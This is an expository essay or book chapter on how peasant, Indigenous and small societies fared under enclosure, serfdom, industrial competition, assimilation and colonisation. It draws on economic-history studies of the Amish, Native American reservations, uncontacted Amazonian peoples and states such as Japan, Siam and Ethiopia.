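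The effect of enclosure on harvests is hard to measure because landowners chose whether to apply. Parishes that had already enclosed most of their land had little to gain, so simply comparing parishes could be misleading. Heldring and colleagues instead used differences in how Parliament handled petitions. Committees, usually made up of local members, checked each petition against a long list of procedural rules. For each parish, the researchers calculated how often petitions from nearby parishes had passed. A high pass rate made enclosure more likely but was unrelated to the parish's earlier wealth or its suitability for wheat.

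By about 1830, enclosure had raised wheat yields by an estimated 45 per cent. Farmers no longer needed their neighbours' agreement to plant turnips or change their crop rotation, and new roads improved access to the fields. Enclosure also made landholding more unequal. The Gini coefficient for land, which runs from 0 when all holdings are equal to 1 when one person owns everything, rose by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74.

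The 45 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 8 to 82 per cent. It also describes parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament. Across all parishes, the estimated average effect on yields was 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or around 10 per cent. The economic historian Robert Allen had earlier found wheat yields only 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes. The 10 per cent estimate is probably a better guide to England as a whole.

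Better harvests did not necessarily help people who had relied on the commons. Suppose a labourer earns £20 a year, and the family gets another £8 worth of milk, fuel and leftover grain from shared land. If enclosure raises the wage to £22 but ends the family's access to that land, the family is £6 a year poorer, even though the parish produces more.

In *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, Humphries (1990) valued common rights and their products at market prices, and challenged the view of many historians that these rights were worth little by the eighteenth century. Women and children used the commons most, so enclosure cut what they contributed to their families and left the families more dependent on wages. Cottagers who used the land by custom but had no legal claim to it do not appear in the official enclosure awards.

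Land records can also hide who lost out. Humphries cites a study of Buckinghamshire villages where tradespeople and professionals from the towns replaced many small farmers after enclosure. Holdings stayed much the same size, so a historian who looked only at size could conclude that the small farmers had survived.

Marx argued that enclosure drove people off the land and into factories. Heldring and colleagues found some support for this in the 1851 census. Migrants from enclosed parishes were more likely than other migrants to move to industrial areas, mostly because enclosed parishes were closer to those areas. But they were no more likely to work in manufacturing.

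### Serfdom tightens in eastern Europe

East of the river Elbe, many peasants kept their plots but lost the freedom to leave. From the late fifteenth to the seventeenth century, lords in Poland, Prussia, Bohemia and Hungary expanded their own farms and made peasants work on them without pay. Historians call this the "second serfdom". Polish law set a minimum of one day's work a week in 1520, and by 1600 three days was common for a family with a full-sized holding.

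Grain exports through the port of Gdańsk rose roughly tenfold between the 1490s and 1618, as growing western cities bought more Polish rye. Many historians have therefore blamed serfdom on the grain trade. A day of forced work that produces 10 kg of rye is worth twice as much to the lord when the price of rye doubles.

But a higher grain price also makes peasants more valuable to other lords, who might tempt them away with better terms. So the grain trade can tighten serfdom only if lords can stop their peasants from leaving. The explanation also fits Russia poorly, because its law code of 1649 bound peasants permanently to the land more than a century before the country exported much grain.

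The economist Evsey Domar offered a different explanation in 1970. Where land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves, so nobody has to work for a landlord or pay much rent. Landowners who want to live off other people's work must therefore stop peasants from moving. The historian Robert Brenner objected that labour was also scarce in western Europe after the Black Death, yet serfdom declined there. He thought western villages were better organised to resist their lords.

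Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested Domar's idea with data from 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757. They found that lords generally demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker. This supports Domar but does not refute Brenner's argument, because the lords in all the villages already had the power to coerce. Scarce labour and high grain prices probably gave lords a reason to tighten serfdom, while weak towns and villages and a state friendly to lords made it possible.

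Some Russian serfs owed a fixed payment, called quitrent, instead of labour. Chayanov explains that these families ran their own farms and met the payment by working harder and consuming less. A lord could keep raising the payment until the family could no longer afford to replace its tools and animals. Getting by on very little helped peasants outlast commercial farms, but it also let lords take more from them.

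The end of serfdom did not always secure the peasants' land. Prussia abolished personal serfdom in 1807, but many peasants had to give their lords a third or a half of their land to gain full ownership of the rest. In 1894, Engels observed that large estates east of the Elbe had been pushing peasants out for centuries. Russia freed its serfs in 1861 but made them pay for their plots until 1907.

### Weavers in Britain and India

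Many rural families also spun yarn or wove cloth at home. In Britain, machines replaced the women's spinning first. Allen (2016) argues in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that losing this income impoverished farm labourers' families, although many people at the time blamed their poverty on high birth rates.

Cheap factory yarn created a boom for the hand weavers, most of them men, who turned it into cloth. Their number peaked at nearly 250,000 around 1810–20, and at the height of the boom they earned two or three times as much as a labourer. Their pay collapsed in the 1820s, and most of the jobs disappeared soon afterwards. By mid-century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

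Allen argues that high wages led to the weavers' replacement. William Horrocks's power loom of 1803 passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The power loom could still be profitable because factories ran for longer hours and paid women less than hand weavers earned. Another new machine prepared the yarn, which let one worker and an assistant run two looms.

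At the cloth prices of the time, a power loom needed a speed of about 38 to earn investors a 15 per cent return. If hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been 11 per cent cheaper, and the loom would have needed a speed of about 64, which manufacturers did not reach until around 1822. Without the boom, inventors would have had to spend much more before they had a machine worth using.

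Linen weavers in the Irish province of Ulster still worked by hand in the 1840s, when power looms had already driven Britain's cotton handloom weavers out of business. The same looms could weave linen with small changes, but labour in Ulster was so cheap that installing them was not profitable. Deaths and emigration during the Great Famine later raised wages, and mills began installing power looms. Until then, low pay had protected the weavers' jobs, much as it protects a family farm from commercial rivals.

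Most displaced weavers could not get an equally good job in the new factories. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers, and that the workers who replaced them were fewer, earned less and faced dangerous conditions. Weavers, few of whom could vote, repeatedly asked Parliament for a minimum wage, which it rejected in 1808.

In India, British yarn and cloth flooded the market from the 1820s. Hand spinning collapsed there too, and many weavers lost their work. Historians disagree about how many, because India had no general census until the 1870s. But hand weaving lasted much longer than in Britain, because wages were lower, cheap factory yarn cut the weavers' costs, and mills struggled to make short runs of silks and saris with patterned borders. Around 1940, India still had about two million handlooms, which made roughly a quarter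 of its cloth.

After independence, India's government reserved some kinds of cloth for hand weavers and subsidised their work. A national survey in 2019–20 counted about 3.5 million handloom workers, roughly half as many as in the late 1980s. Most were women, and two-thirds of weaving households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, or about $70. Some British hand weavers have a more profitable niche. By law, only cloth that islanders weave at home in the Outer Hebrides can be sold as Harris Tweed.

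### Votes, subsidies and the children who left

English villagers had little political protection against enclosure, because fewer than one person in ten could vote. Peasants in later periods often had more influence. France gave all men the vote in 1848, when most of them lived in the countryside, and raised tariffs on imported grain in the 1880s and 1890s.

From the 1960s, western European governments supported farmers through the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept crop prices high. In the mid-1980s the policy accounted for about 70 per cent of the European Community's budget. It now relies mainly on direct payments and accounts for about a third of the European Union's budget. Since most of these payments depend on how much land a farm has, about 80 per cent of the money goes to 20 per cent of the recipients.

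Even so, support can keep a small farm going. In the earlier example, the family left when each member's chance of a job in town reached 0.9, because it could expect to earn 270 there and only 240 at home. A subsidy of 40 would raise the farm's income to 280, so the family would stay.

Land reform had a similar effect in Japan. Under American occupation after the Second World War, the government bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to their tenants. The share of farmland that tenants worked fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Farmers became loyal supporters of the governing party, which protected them from imported rice. Many families kept their small farms and worked them at weekends, even as factory and office jobs replaced farming as their main livelihood.

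Heldring and colleagues note that some studies of land reform find that giving land to small farmers raises output, while others find that it lowers output, for example when governments break up large farms that had benefited from their size.

Subsidies and land reform slowed the move out of farming, but they couldn't match the rise in wages elsewhere. In the example, if pay in town doubles to 200, three workers who each have a 0.7 chance of a job there can expect to earn 420 in total. The subsidy would have to grow from 40 to 180 to keep them on the farm.

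In most rich countries, peasant farming shrank mainly because farmers' children took better-paid work. Since 1955, the number of French farms has fallen at an average rate of about 56 per cent every thirty years. If every farmer had stayed until retirement, fewer than half of the farms would have passed to a successor. Neighbours bought or rented much of the land, so the remaining farms grew.

Those who stayed did not always share in the gains. Around 1960 the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a village in southwestern France where the eldest sons, who inherited the farms, had once been the most desirable husbands. They could no longer find wives, because young women preferred to marry men in the towns.

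Where towns offer too few jobs, families often divide the farm among their children. Lowder and colleagues found that the world's average farm shrank between 1961 and 2010, largely because the number of farms grew in low- and middle-income countries.

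## Absorption and deliberate separation

The young people who left French villages for the towns gave up a livelihood, but they took jobs in a nation they already belonged to. When the children of a small society leave in the same way, that society can disappear within a few generations, even as the number of its descendants grows. Some groups have avoided this by staying separate from the larger society, but someone has to fund and enforce the separation.

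### More descendants, fewer speakers

In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, everyone speaks the community's own language, and one in five marries an outsider in each generation. Every couple has two children, but only couples from within the community raise theirs in its language, and the children of mixed couples all marry outsiders. Even without an epidemic, a war or a ban on the language, the original 1,000 people have about 3,000 living descendants after three generations, of whom 512 speak it.

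People who move to a town for wage work often marry outsiders they meet there, and they use the town's language with employers and customers. They may then speak it to their children to help them at school. Each family may have good reasons for switching, but every switch makes the old language less useful to the families who still speak it.

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) looked for worldwide patterns in this process. They rated the endangerment of 6,511 languages, more than 90 per cent of those spoken today, on a seven-level scale. About 37 per cent were losing or had lost their first-language speakers, and about one in eight of these had none left.

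The researchers tested 51 possible predictors of language endangerment. They adjusted for relatedness and distance between languages, because languages that are related or close together tend to face similar conditions. Five predictors stood out worldwide.

| Link with endangerment | Predictor |
|---|---|
| More endangered | Denser roads nearby |
| More endangered | More years of schooling in the country |
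| More endangered | More endangered languages nearby |
| Less endangered | More first-language speakers |
| Less endangered | More neighbouring languages in direct contact |

Contact with other languages doesn't by itself seem to endanger a language, since people who live among many small languages often speak several without giving up their own. Rugged land, which keeps neighbours apart, didn't consistently protect languages either. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads matter because they link remote villages to towns where business and government use a dominant language, and roads also bring outsiders in.

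Schooling predicted endangerment much better than income or life expectancy did, so schooling is probably not just a sign of economic development. A later review, *Language endangerment*, explains that an unadjusted comparison could make poverty look like a threat to languages, because the tropics have many small languages and many poor countries. After adjustment, the link between national income and endangerment disappears, but the links with roads and schooling remain.

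The best model explains 34 per cent of the variation in endangerment, and schooling accounts for only part of that. The schooling figures are also national averages, so they cannot show whether the children who stayed longest in school were the ones who lost their language. But Bromham and colleagues cite a study of a remote Indigenous community in northern Australia, where people with more schooling used less of the Indigenous language.

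The number of speakers was the strongest predictor of endangerment, but it is also partly a result, because languages lose speakers as people abandon them. Some languages in Papua New Guinea are secure with only a few hundred speakers. Domari, an Indo-European language, has more than 250,000 speakers but is endangered because too few children are learning it.

National policies supporting teaching in minority languages had no detectable effect worldwide. Governments often fail to carry out these policies, and some of the policies have a different purpose. The US Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, mainly used children's first languages to help them learn English.

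Bromham and colleagues expect that, without new efforts to teach children, at least 1,500 languages will lose their last first-language speakers by the end of the century. This forecast is more secure than the explanation of why languages are lost, because it relies mainly on the ages of today's speakers. A language that no child learns will lose its last first-language speaker within a lifetime, though people may still revive it from recordings and texts.

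### Chosen and forced assimilation

A family chooses assimilation if it could have kept its old way of life without punishment, and is forced into it if someone took that option away. Many cases fall in between. The Agta who took wage work near Casiguran chose their jobs, and some preferred them, but they had not chosen to lose the forest.

Boarding schools for Indigenous children in Canada and the United States were a clear case of forced absorption. From the late nineteenth century, both governments sent children to schools far from their families, where staff punished them for speaking their own languages. American officials could withhold food rations from parents who refused to send a child. About 150,000 children attended the Canadian schools, and researchers have documented more than 4,000 deaths there. A US federal investigation confirmed at least 973 deaths in American schools.

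*The Long-Term Effects of American Indian Boarding Schools* (Gregg, 2018) compares reservations by the share of their students who went to off-reservation boarding schools between 1911 and 1932. Reservations that sent a larger share now have higher incomes, less poverty and more high school graduates. They also have smaller families and more people who speak only English.

Communities that sent more children might have differed from the start, so Gregg also used each reservation's distance from the nearest boarding school that later closed. Officials could more easily send children to a nearby school, and a closed school cannot raise local incomes today. This method supported the same results, but it assumes that distance from the school had no other lasting effect on the reservation.

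The schools therefore seem to have done much of what officials intended, including replacing languages. But data on today's reservations leave out the children who died and the students who never came back. The higher incomes also don't show that children had to leave home to benefit from school. Bromham and colleagues cite research finding that pupils taught partly in their first language usually do better overall and learn the national language just as well.

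In the 1990 census, reservations where more people spoke an Indigenous language had much lower incomes. This could be taken as support for the view of many federal agents that Native Americans could prosper only by assimilating, but an essay from the Hoover Institution attributes the pattern to close supervision by federal officials, which kept local customs out of reservation government. Remoteness could also explain some of the pattern, since it helps to preserve a language but makes jobs scarce.

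### How the Amish stay separate

The Amish are a Christian group, descended from Swiss and German Anabaptists, who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. They are probably the best-known enclave in a rich country, a bounded community that keeps its own rules inside the larger economy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, compared with 318,390 in 2017. The yearly growth rate over those nine years was

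(421,200/318,390)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 3.2 per cent,

which gives a doubling time of ln(2)/ln(1.032) ≈ 22 years. In the latest year the population grew by about 10,245, or 2.5 per cent, a rate that would double it in 28 years. One year's estimate may be off, so this isn't strong evidence of a slowdown.

Few outsiders join the Amish, so their growth comes from large families whose children stay. Penn State reports that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, and Elizabethtown College estimates that at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as young adults. Leaving aside early deaths, each couple adds about 5.2 members to the next generation. If the same share joined but women had only 1.6 children, roughly the American average, the Amish population would shrink by about a third each generation. At the current birth rate, it would hold steady even if two-thirds of young people left.

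The Amish decide about technology locally. Each church district has 20 to 40 households and its own largely unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*. When some members start using a new device, the ministers discuss whether it would weaken family life or make neighbours less dependent on one another. They may forbid it, allow it with limits or wait and see. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members review the rules and say whether they accept them. A serious disagreement can delay communion or eventually split the district.

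The resulting rules often allow people to use a technology without owning it or bringing it into the house. Most districts forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver, and many allow a shared telephone in a shed. Members who break the rules and refuse to change may face shunning, in which other members stop eating or doing business with them. Young people who leave before baptism usually avoid shunning, but they may still find it hard to leave because Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade and most of their relatives are in the church. High retention therefore doesn't prove that everyone who stays is content.

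The Amish take part in the wider economy. Farmland is expensive, and many families now make a living from carpentry, construction or small shops that serve outsiders. They use outside hospitals and often pay the bills from church funds. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, partly to find cheaper land and suitable work.

The Amish enforce their own rules inside the community, but they also rely on American law to protect them from outsiders who might otherwise take their land. Anyone who wants an Amish farm has to buy it, because the owner has the same legal title as any other American. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. The Amish refuse military service but live under the protection of the US armed forces. Their income tax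 helps pay for that protection, and they pay for public schools as well as their own.

### Governing a reservation

Native nations have much less control over the terms of their separation, because the government that protects their boundaries also took most of their land. The Economic Policy Institute counts 574 federally recognised tribes with authority over more than 60 million acres, on 325 reservations and other land. They run their own governments, and many have police and courts, which they fund with federal money and income from their own businesses.

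In the nineteenth century, US federal officials often put several bands that had governed themselves separately on one reservation. Dippel (2014), in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*, finds that reservations formed this way are 30 per cent poorer today, although their members shared an ethnicity and a language. A shopkeeper, for instance, might not risk building on such a reservation if a new council led by a rival band could cancel the lease.

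Tribes without a strong central government might have been poorer anyway. In a 2011 draft, Dippel combines anthropological records of how politically united each tribe had been with historical records of which bands ended up on each reservation. The income gap remains even between reservations of the same tribe. Dippel also uses historical mining rushes, which led to more centralised reservations for reasons that had little to do with the bands' own politics. The evidence suggests that lasting divisions weakened local government and, through it, the economy.

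Self-government also seems to raise incomes, but with more risk. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 was supposed to promote it, but the Bureau of Indian Affairs closely supervised tribal governments. Frye and Parker (2021), in *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations*, compared reservations with and without federal oversight under the Act. Those without this oversight had 12 to 15 per cent higher income per person in 2016, after allowing for differences in the 1930s. Their incomes also varied more widely, and some did badly. Tribes had voted on whether to accept the Act, so those that rejected it may already have had stronger leadership or other advantages.

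American Indians' real income per person almost doubled between 1990 and 2015, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Sovereignty and improved economic outcomes for American Indians*. Tribal governments gained authority over the same period, but many also opened casinos, and the Economic Policy Institute attributes much of the increase to gaming revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Why Some US Indian Reservations Prosper While Others Struggle* (2026) argues that institutions explain more of the difference between reservations than casinos, natural resources or location. It reports that each extra point on a 13-point index of property rights, regulation and governance goes with about $1,800 more in median household income.

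That figure is only a correlation, and richer reservations can more easily afford good courts and staff. The two explanations also overlap, because a tribe needs a working government to run and regulate a casino.

Congress can still reduce tribes' powers, as it did under allotment. Tribes can lobby, vote and sue, but they cannot stop it from doing so. Cornell and Kalt (2022), in *American Indian Self-Determination*, analysed thousands of bill sponsorships since 1970 and found that Republican support for tribal self-determination fell sharply from the late 1990s and has not recovered.

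### Peoples who avoid contact

Some peoples keep outsiders away. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, including 124 in Brazil. "Uncontacted" here means that they avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. They know outsiders exist and may occasionally meet some. Many leave crossed spears or traps on paths as a warning.

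Survival campaigns for these peoples' right to refuse contact, so this is an advocate's estimate. It counted a group only if it had direct accounts from at least two sources or evidence that a government had verified. Its total is far higher than the 30 to 50 isolated societies in Amazonia that Walker and colleagues cited in 2023. Counting rules may explain some of the gap. Survival follows Brazil's practice of counting separate groups even if they belong to the same people, so the isolated Yanomami in Brazil count as eight. But in Peru, it counts all the scattered Mashco Piro groups as one.

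Survival also assessed the threats to each group.

| Threat | Share of peoples and groups |
|---|---|
| Resource extraction of any kind | 96% |
| Logging | nearly 65% |
| Mining | more than 40% |
| Drug trafficking gangs | more than 30% |
| Agribusiness | more than 20% |
| Government-backed infrastructure | at least 19% |
| Missionaries | more than 16% |

Survival's researchers warn that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years if current activities continue. This is a judgement about groups that nobody can safely count. The shares show how common each danger is, not how likely it is to destroy a group. But the danger is real, given how many people earlier contacts killed.

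### Controlled contact or no contact?

In June 2015, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* that governments should plan contact with isolated peoples. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises their case. They thought these peoples could not stay isolated indefinitely, and that leaving them alone exposed them to accidental meetings with loggers, miners and smugglers. A planned expedition could instead bring interpreters, food and medical staff who would stay for at least a year. Hill added that people who had left isolation often said they had stayed away because they feared death or slavery.

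Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* replied that many people had died in the contacts Walker and Hill used as examples. Brazil had organised contact for decades, but its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, stopped in the late 1980s because of the deaths that followed, and protected the land instead. FUNAI also rejected the new proposal, in a letter quoted in a 2016 news report by Jo Griffin.

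In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to Science, Feather (2015) warned that oil companies, loggers and governments would use controlled contact to reach the resources on isolated peoples' land. Peru officially left these peoples alone but had already opened about a third of one protected area to gas extraction. Feather also said academics and governments had no right to decide for these peoples. In a second letter, the anthropologist John Bodley wrote that contact could mean joining the global poor. He thought legal protection could work if governments enforced it, and noted that Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon had gained title to 106,585 square kilometres by 2012.

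Much of the dispute is about what governments would do. Suppose planned contact with a group of 100 people would kill five of them, while accidental contact would kill 40. If loggers roam the forest and the yearly chance of accidental contact is 5 per cent, the chance of it happening within twenty years is 64 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is about 26. Planned contact would then save lives. If guards reduce the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected number of deaths falls to about four, and the group is slightly safer left alone.

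Walker and Hill favored contact and their critics favored isolation, and each side tended to compare its own policy done well with the other done badly. Either policy, done well, needs a government that will spend money in remote places and stand up to loggers and miners. A government that cannot keep a road closed may also fail to keep doctors in a forest camp for a year. The calculation also leaves out whether isolated people consent to contact, which nobody can ask them without making contact.

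Walker and Hill later narrowed their proposal. In 2016, they and a co-author advised governments to monitor growing groups by satellite and leave them alone (Walker and colleagues). They recommended contact only if a group was not growing and a well-organised team was available. By 2023, Walker and other colleagues thought the growth of the large Pano-speaking group in Acre gave tentative support to no-contact policies, but they still considered small, cut-off groups extremely vulnerable. The two sides therefore now disagree much less about large groups than about small ones, which have the most to lose from being wrongly contacted or wrongly left alone.

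Isolated peoples can threaten or attack intruders, but they depend on others to file lawsuits and lobby governments, and often on Indigenous neighbours to patrol the land. In the Arariboia territory in northeastern Brazil, Guajajara volunteers known as the Guardians protect forest that they share with isolated Awá. Survival reports that the Guardians have closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads that existed when they began, and that attackers have killed six Guardians.

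On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a government post near a Guajajara village in Arariboia. They apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Nobody knows why they came. Brazil sent FUNAI staff and health workers and said it would not encourage further contact but would let the Awá decide.

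Peru has been less willing to protect such land. Heath (2026) reports in *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory* that the commission responsible for isolated peoples refused to reserve a forest territory for the Mashco Piro, who number about 750. A logging company had already built a bridge there in August 2025 to take bulldozers further into the forest.

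## Which conditions went with survival

Isolated peoples in the Amazon have remote forest to hide in, the Amish have American property law, and the Comanche had horses and guns. Each case suggests a different reason for survival, and there are enough cases that a writer could find support for almost any reason. Comparing many societies at once reduces the risk of choosing cases to fit a conclusion. The broadest comparisons use whole countries.

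### Which countries Europe colonised

In *Who was colonized and when?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) studied why Western European powers took over some countries early, others late and a few not at all. Countries with a longer history of farming and of organised states, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become colonies, and those that did tended to do so later.

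An earlier version by the same three economists, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), covers 111 countries that hold about 95 per cent of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them between 1463 and 1937. The model estimates a country's chance of becoming a colony from factors that include its early development, distance from Europe, latitude and how well its climate suits malaria. The measures of early development are how long its people had farmed, how long they had lived under states, and whether they used technologies such as writing, ploughs, firearms and steel by 1500.

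The full model scores 0.56 on a scale where 0 means it does no better than giving every country the same chance and 1 means a perfect fit. Early development alone scores 0.25, and the other measures alone score about 0.5. These two scores add up to more than 0.56 because early development and the other measures partly account for the same differences between countries, so we can't say exactly how much each contributed.

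Distance protected countries from colonisation, especially distance over land. A kilometre overland gave 11 to 16 times as much protection as a kilometre by sea, close to some estimates of the difference in transport costs before railways. Malaria delayed colonisation but did not significantly reduce the chance of it. That fits the history of tropical Africa, where Europeans held little beyond the coast until quinine and steamboats let them move inland.

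Nine of the 19 countries that escaped Western European colonisation still lost their self-rule to another power. The study concerns only overseas colonies of Western Europe, so it counts as never colonised Kazakhstan and six other former Soviet republics, which Russia had annexed, and South Korea and Taiwan, which Japan ruled. The other ten include Liberia, which settlers from the United States founded. Leaving out the former Soviet republics lowers the full model's score only to 0.50, so the findings don't depend on them.

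*Land productivity and colonization* (2022) adds land quality to the predictors, using data on 136 present-day countries. Europeans were more likely to colonise places with naturally productive land, and they stayed there longer, probably because colonists needed food and could export the surplus. Several of the earlier predictors were no longer significant once the model included land. These results support the idea that poor farmland can protect its residents. They also make the size of the other effects less certain, since the estimates depend on what else is in the model.

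Hariri (2012), in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, distinguishes countries strong enough to resist colonisation from those with enough of a state for colonisers to rule through it, as the British did with India's princes. Where states were less developed, Europeans found conquest easier and often brought in settlers and their own institutions. A moderately strong state might therefore lose its self-rule but still help its people keep their land.

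### Why small societies are missing

These studies cannot explain why one band of foragers survived and another did not, because each country is a single observation. Brazil counts once, as a colony of Portugal, although some of its peoples died out, some recovered and some still avoid contact.

Henn and Robinson (2025), in *Africa as a Success Story*, find that at most 2 per cent of Africa's political communities before colonisation were states. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary (2026), Africa had about 45,000 political communities in 1880, and an estimated 44 per cent of Africans lived in the few that resembled states. A regression that compares modern countries replaces these 45,000 communities with about fifty observations.

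Counting historical states instead of modern countries helps, but only with the larger societies. The standard list used in international relations has 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, according to Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219. Their *Before Colonization* (2025) finds that the world had more states in 1825 than it has today, and that European colonialism then ended a great many of them.

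Their dataset still leaves out any group of fewer than 10,000 people. An earlier version set the minimum at 100,000 and had 119 fewer states (Butcher and Griffiths 2020, *Codebook*). The Brazilian societies that Hamilton and colleagues followed through contact had a median of 189 people, less than a fiftieth of the current minimum.

A people can also survive the end of its state, though it loses self-rule. In the dataset, the Māori polity of Waikato ends in 1835, but descendants of its people won a settlement from the New Zealand government in 1995.

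Wieland looked more closely at over a hundred West African states and found that Europeans were more likely to destroy those near colonial forts. Further inland, where Europeans had little military power, they tended to leave rulers in place and govern through them. All the forts stood on the coast, so this pattern may partly reflect other features of coastal states, such as the political instability that the slave trade had caused. A strong government did not guarantee survival. The British dismantled the Ashanti kingdom, one of the most powerful in the region, and when it returned decades later it had much less power.

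### States that adopted their rivals' methods

Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia are the best-known states that fended off European rule by adopting European methods. *Persistence or Reversal of Fortune?* calls Japan's approach "defensive modernization" and notes that other Asian powers later took it up. All three gave up a good deal to stay independent, and smaller peoples near them often lost more.

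American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Treaties then limited its import duties and had foreigners tried in their own consuls' courts. After a civil war that began in 1868, a new government abolished the feudal domains, taxed land in cash and drafted commoners into an army trained by French and later German officers. The samurai lost their stipends and their monopoly on fighting, and the government crushed their last major revolt in 1877. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It ended the consular courts in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

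The same government took over Hokkaido, the home of the Ainu, who lived mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering. Japanese settlers soon outnumbered them, and an 1899 law gave Ainu families small plots to try to turn them into farmers. Japan also colonized Taiwan and Korea.

Siam accepted similar limits on its courts and tariffs in a treaty with Britain in 1855. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, hired foreign advisers, built railways and replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials. But Siam could not defeat a European power. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way upriver to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claim to most of what is now Laos. By 1909 it had also ceded western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain.

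Much of this land belonged to vassal rulers, so Siam could lose it without losing its core. Butcher and Griffiths find that most non-Western states of the time had fuzzy borders and left local leaders a lot of autonomy. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of Siam's central river basin, which made it a buffer between their colonies. Meanwhile, Bangkok took power from the local rulers of Chiang Mai in the north and Patani in the south.

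Ethiopia relied more on buying weapons than on rebuilding its government. Emperor Menelik II bought large numbers of rifles from European suppliers, including Italy. Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate under the Italian text of an 1889 treaty, which differed from the Amharic text much as the two versions of the Treaty of Waitangi differed. At Adwa in 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian army of fewer than 20,000. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept Eritrea.

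Menelik's armies were also conquering peoples to the south. Gomma, a small kingdom on Butcher and Griffiths's list of states, lost its independence to Ethiopia in 1886. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas. It captured the capital in seven months and held the country until 1941, so Ertan and colleagues count Ethiopia as colonised.

Egypt began reforming earlier than any of these states and still lost its independence. From the 1820s its governor, Muhammad Ali, built a conscript army and state factories and sent students to Europe. In 1840–41 European powers made Egypt give up most of its conquests and shrink its army. Later rulers borrowed heavily for railways, canals and palaces, and in 1876 Egypt stopped paying on a debt of about £90 million. British and French officials took charge of its finances. Egyptian army officers led a revolt against foreign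 control, and in 1882 Britain invaded and stayed.

Japan and Siam borrowed little abroad until around 1900, so foreign creditors had less power over them. But Egypt also had the Suez Canal, which Britain badly wanted to control.

Hawai'i had a written constitution by 1840, and Britain and France recognised its independence in 1843. Epidemics had already killed a large part of its population. By 1890 about 40,000 Native Hawaiians were left, a minority of the islands' population. In 1893 a group made up largely of American businessmen overthrew the queen while US marines were ashore nearby, and the United States annexed Hawai'i in 1898.

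We cannot tell from only five states how much debt, geography, population or military reform mattered. Historians also discuss these five because their success or failure was striking, so a fair test would include every state that tried to adopt European methods.

### Eight conditions compared

This table lists the outcomes that each condition most plausibly helped bring about. It also lists counter-cases, which had at least part of the condition but still suffered a major loss.

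| Condition | Outcomes helped | Best supporting case | Best counter-case | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land of little use to newcomers | People, land, livelihood | Rhine–Meuse foragers | Kazakh herders, whose animals the state seized | Moderate: several regions and one cross-country study |
| Numbers and disease exposure | People | Larger groups in Brazil | Central Mexico, which had numbers but no exposure | Strong for people, weak for other outcomes |
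| Goods or labour newcomers needed | People, livelihood | Cochineal towns in Mexico | The Taíno, whom the Spanish worked to death | Moderate: one large study and scattered cases |
| Capacity to impose costs | Land, self-rule | Ethiopia in 1896 | The Comanche by 1875 | Moderate: many cases, but protection was often temporary |
| A government able to negotiate | Land, self-rule | Tlaxcala | Hawai'i | Weak: a handful of cases |
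| Enforceable legal standing | Land, language, self-rule | The Amish | The Cherokee after their court victory | Moderate: many recent cases, but few good comparisons |
| Speed of adoption | Self-rule | Japan | Egypt | Weak: a handful of states |
| Allies or divided rivals | Land, self-rule | Siam | The Dzungars, whose rivals made treaties with each other | Weak: a handful of cases |

The evidence is strongest for the survival of people, because censuses and genomes can measure it. It is weakest for the survival of languages, where it rests mainly on the higher share of Indigenous-language speakers on Brazil's Indigenous Lands. The evidence on adoption comes almost entirely from states with armies and tax collectors, so we can infer little from it about a band of 189 people.

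### Conditions that worked only together

The best evidence on the value of having something newcomers need comes from Mexico. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) follows 1,093 Indigenous settlements from a Spanish survey of 1548 until about 1790. Their average population fell from 2,377 to 128 by 1646. By 1790, 36 per cent had disappeared, but 13 per cent were larger than at the start.

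An Aztec tribute list recorded what many of the towns had produced before the conquest. Some made cochineal, a red dye from a domesticated insect. Europeans paid well for it, and British and French spies repeatedly failed to raise the fragile insects overseas. Raising them took skill and constant care, which made forced labour on plantations impractical, so the Spanish left production to Indigenous communities.

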